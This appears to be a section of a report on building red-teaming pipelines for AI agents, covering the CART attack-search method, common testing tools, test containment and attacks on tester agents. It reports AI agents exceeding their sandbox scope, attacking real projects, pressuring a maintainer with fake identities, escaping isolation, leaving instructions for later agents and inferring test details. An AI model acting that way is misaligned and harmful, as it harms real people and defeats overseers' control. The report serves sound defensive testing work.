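*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research released in September 2026, is a design for the step that searches for new attacks. A Challenger model writes a test, a Target model responds and a Judge model scores the response. CART stores each result and uses it to choose the next test. When the Target is an agent, it works with mock tools that record its calls and return fixed replies. A planted marker shows whether the agent obeyed an injected instruction.

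CART begins by testing each of its 12 categories of risk once. Later, it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between known weaknesses and neglected areas. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, it draws a random number

θ ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The Beta distribution here describes which failure rates are plausible given the results so far. It is wide after a few tests and narrow after many.

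Suppose that payment fraud has produced 3 failures in 10 tests and data leaks have produced none in 2. In a choice between the two, CART would pick data leaks about 33% of the time, because two clean tests prove little. After 20 clean tests, that would drop to about 1%. This is sensible within one version, but a new version may have introduced a leak, so a company using this method should reset the counts for each build.

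The Challenger also receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and must write a test that differs from them. This keeps it from repeatedly rewording one successful test. CART labels each test by origin, so reviewers can tell whether it replays a stored case, adapts one or is new.

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying stored cases unchanged, using the same Judge for both. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on collections of general risks, harmful requests and agent tasks. CART found a higher failure rate for every model that had a replay result. The gap was largest on agent tasks, where replay found almost no failures.

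These failure rates include false statements and needless refusals, so they aren't attack success rates. Needless refusals were among the most common failures in the collection of harmful requests. CART also returns to areas where it has already found failures, which raises the rate. The results show that CART searches better than replay does, but they don't measure how often a deployed model would fail.

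The choice of Challenger can affect the failure rate more than the system under test does. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. It averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that upgraded its attack generator between releases could see the failure rate more than quadruple without any change to its application. It should run any new generator on both the old and new versions of the application before comparing them.

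The rate also depended on the Judge. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, it was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. Each Judge's verdicts also influenced the later tests, so the gap doesn't measure strictness alone. In a separate check, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with the original in 98.9% of reviews. No people took part in this check, so the models may have shared the same mistakes.

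Each pairing ran only once, and the study reports no confidence intervals. The failure rates changed little near the end of the runs with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, but a second run might have settled at a different rate. CART tests single models and single agents, so the supplier-payments company would have to add the handoffs between agents. It would also have to replace the Judge with its own verifier wherever possible.

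### What the common testing tools provide

A company can build parts of the pipeline with open-source tools, including Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Tool | What it can run | How it can check results | Main work left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Listed test cases and generated attacks, against a model or a whole application | Text rules, custom code or a model judge | Code that reads the supplier file and ledger |
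| garak | A library of known attacks on a model or web service | Detectors that examine the output | Checking anything that happens outside the reply |
| PyRIT | Single attacks and conversations that adapt to the target's replies | Rules, classifiers, custom code or a model judge | The simulated company and a check of its records |
| Inspect | Tasks for models and agents with tools | Custom code, which can inspect the test environment, or a model judge | The simulated company, the attacks and the verifier |

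garak suits a quick scan of a new model for known weaknesses. Promptfoo fits easily into a software build, and PyRIT is more useful for developing attacks over several turns. Inspect is the closest match for checking state, because its scoring code can open files in the environment after the agent has finished. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect carries out a model's tool actions in a sandbox to limit its access to other systems.

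None of the tools can determine who has authority to change a supplier's account, so the company has to supply that rule. It also has to connect the four agents, save their messages and decide which outcomes count as harm. A tool's built-in score may be based only on the final reply, which can't show whether money moved.

### Keeping the tests contained

Tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour can cause real harm if agents can reach systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, AISI tested agents on breaking into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer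 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents reached the internet through access AISI had given them to download tools, not by breaking out of a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then shut down the runs within an hour. Dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran could have caught the problem sooner.

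One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. Resetting the sandbox wouldn't have removed these instructions. Because of them, the runs were no longer independent, which would undermine any success rate calculated from those runs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a different failure from the same month, in which its models got past the isolation around an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Only a day earlier, OpenAI had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then strengthened its isolation, but agents escaped again in September and the company paused training for a second time, according to Kahn's *OpenAI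 pauses training a second time* (2026). Sandboxes, like applications, need retesting after they are repaired.

A configuration error can have the same effect as an escape. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of runs that had also been online. Anthropic discovered that group in August and only then found the fourth incident, in a run from January. The supplier-payments pipeline should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every test session, and stop if it succeeds.

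The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for these controls. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

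Impossible tasks may add to the danger. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the permitted scope to solve the challenge. This doesn't fully explain the incident, since agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. Still, a health check that completes each ordinary task by the intended route would remove one source of pressure to exceed the scope and make the benign task results more accurate.

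AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practising the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers tests of cyber capabilities, which are more dangerous than sending fake invoices to payment agents, but the same measures would suit the supplier-payments company.

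The company's main risks are emailing a real supplier and paying real money. Its test copy should have a fake mail server, a fake bank and a network that allows connections only to the model provider. The names should also be fake, because real details can leak from a test environment and may help an agent recognise that it is in a test. In another AISI test, an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox worked out the name of the organisation, the full name of the person running the test and part of the cloud set-up.

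### When the target attacks the tester

An attack generator reads what its target produces, so a hostile target can attack it in return. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) examined this risk in 12 open-source agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems. In 10 of them, an attacker who controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the tester could take over the computer of the person running the test. Three of these 10 agents had no sandbox, and the other seven had one that didn't prevent the takeover.

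The attacks worked with leading models and didn't depend on explicit instructions to the agent. Pasquini and colleagues therefore advise designing the system as if its model were already malicious, and giving the model as little access as possible to keys and other machines. This is more dependable than trying to train the model to resist every trick.

The supplier-payments company owns its target, so the danger is smaller. But its testers may copy real emails into the test environment, including some from real attackers, and their stored attacks are written to mislead models. A model that sorts or summarises those attacks could obey one, so it shouldn't be able to change the verifier, approve a release or reach the company's real systems. The attack generator needs the same restrictions, and its keys should work only on the test copy and have a spending limit.

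### Cost, frequency and review

Model calls are likely to be the largest running cost. A round of CART needs about three calls, one for each role, not counting tool steps or retries. The supplier-payments application needs at least four for its own agents. Checking the ledger with a program adds almost nothing to the cost. If a full run costs 50 cents, the 1,000 runs suggested earlier for each version cost $500. Running the old version alongside the new one adds to that, but single-agent tests are cheaper.

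Time is less of a problem because separate searches can run in parallel, although each attempt within a search has to wait for the previous one. At two minutes per attempt, 40 searches of 15 attempts each would take 20 hours in sequence, but half an hour if all 40 ran at once.

After every edit, the company could run the health checks, a sample of ordinary tasks and the changed agent's own tests. Each night it could replay some stored attacks and test the unaltered build. It could save the full set of replays, hidden attacks and new searches for when a version is ready for release or the provider changes a model. A very short search isn't a good replacement for a full one. In a 99-round CART run, the first failure didn't appear until round 13.

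Someone in security who didn't build the new version should be the first to read every verified success and a sample of the failed attacks. Finance staff should settle unclear cases, because they know what a properly approved change of bank details looks like. The developers then repair the fault, but they shouldn't be able to alter the verifier or close the finding themselves.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, recommends regular red teaming and human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Releasing a version that the pipeline has blocked is a high-impact action. If the company has an urgent reason to release one, a named manager should record the reason and set a deadline for the developers to fix the fault or withdraw the version.
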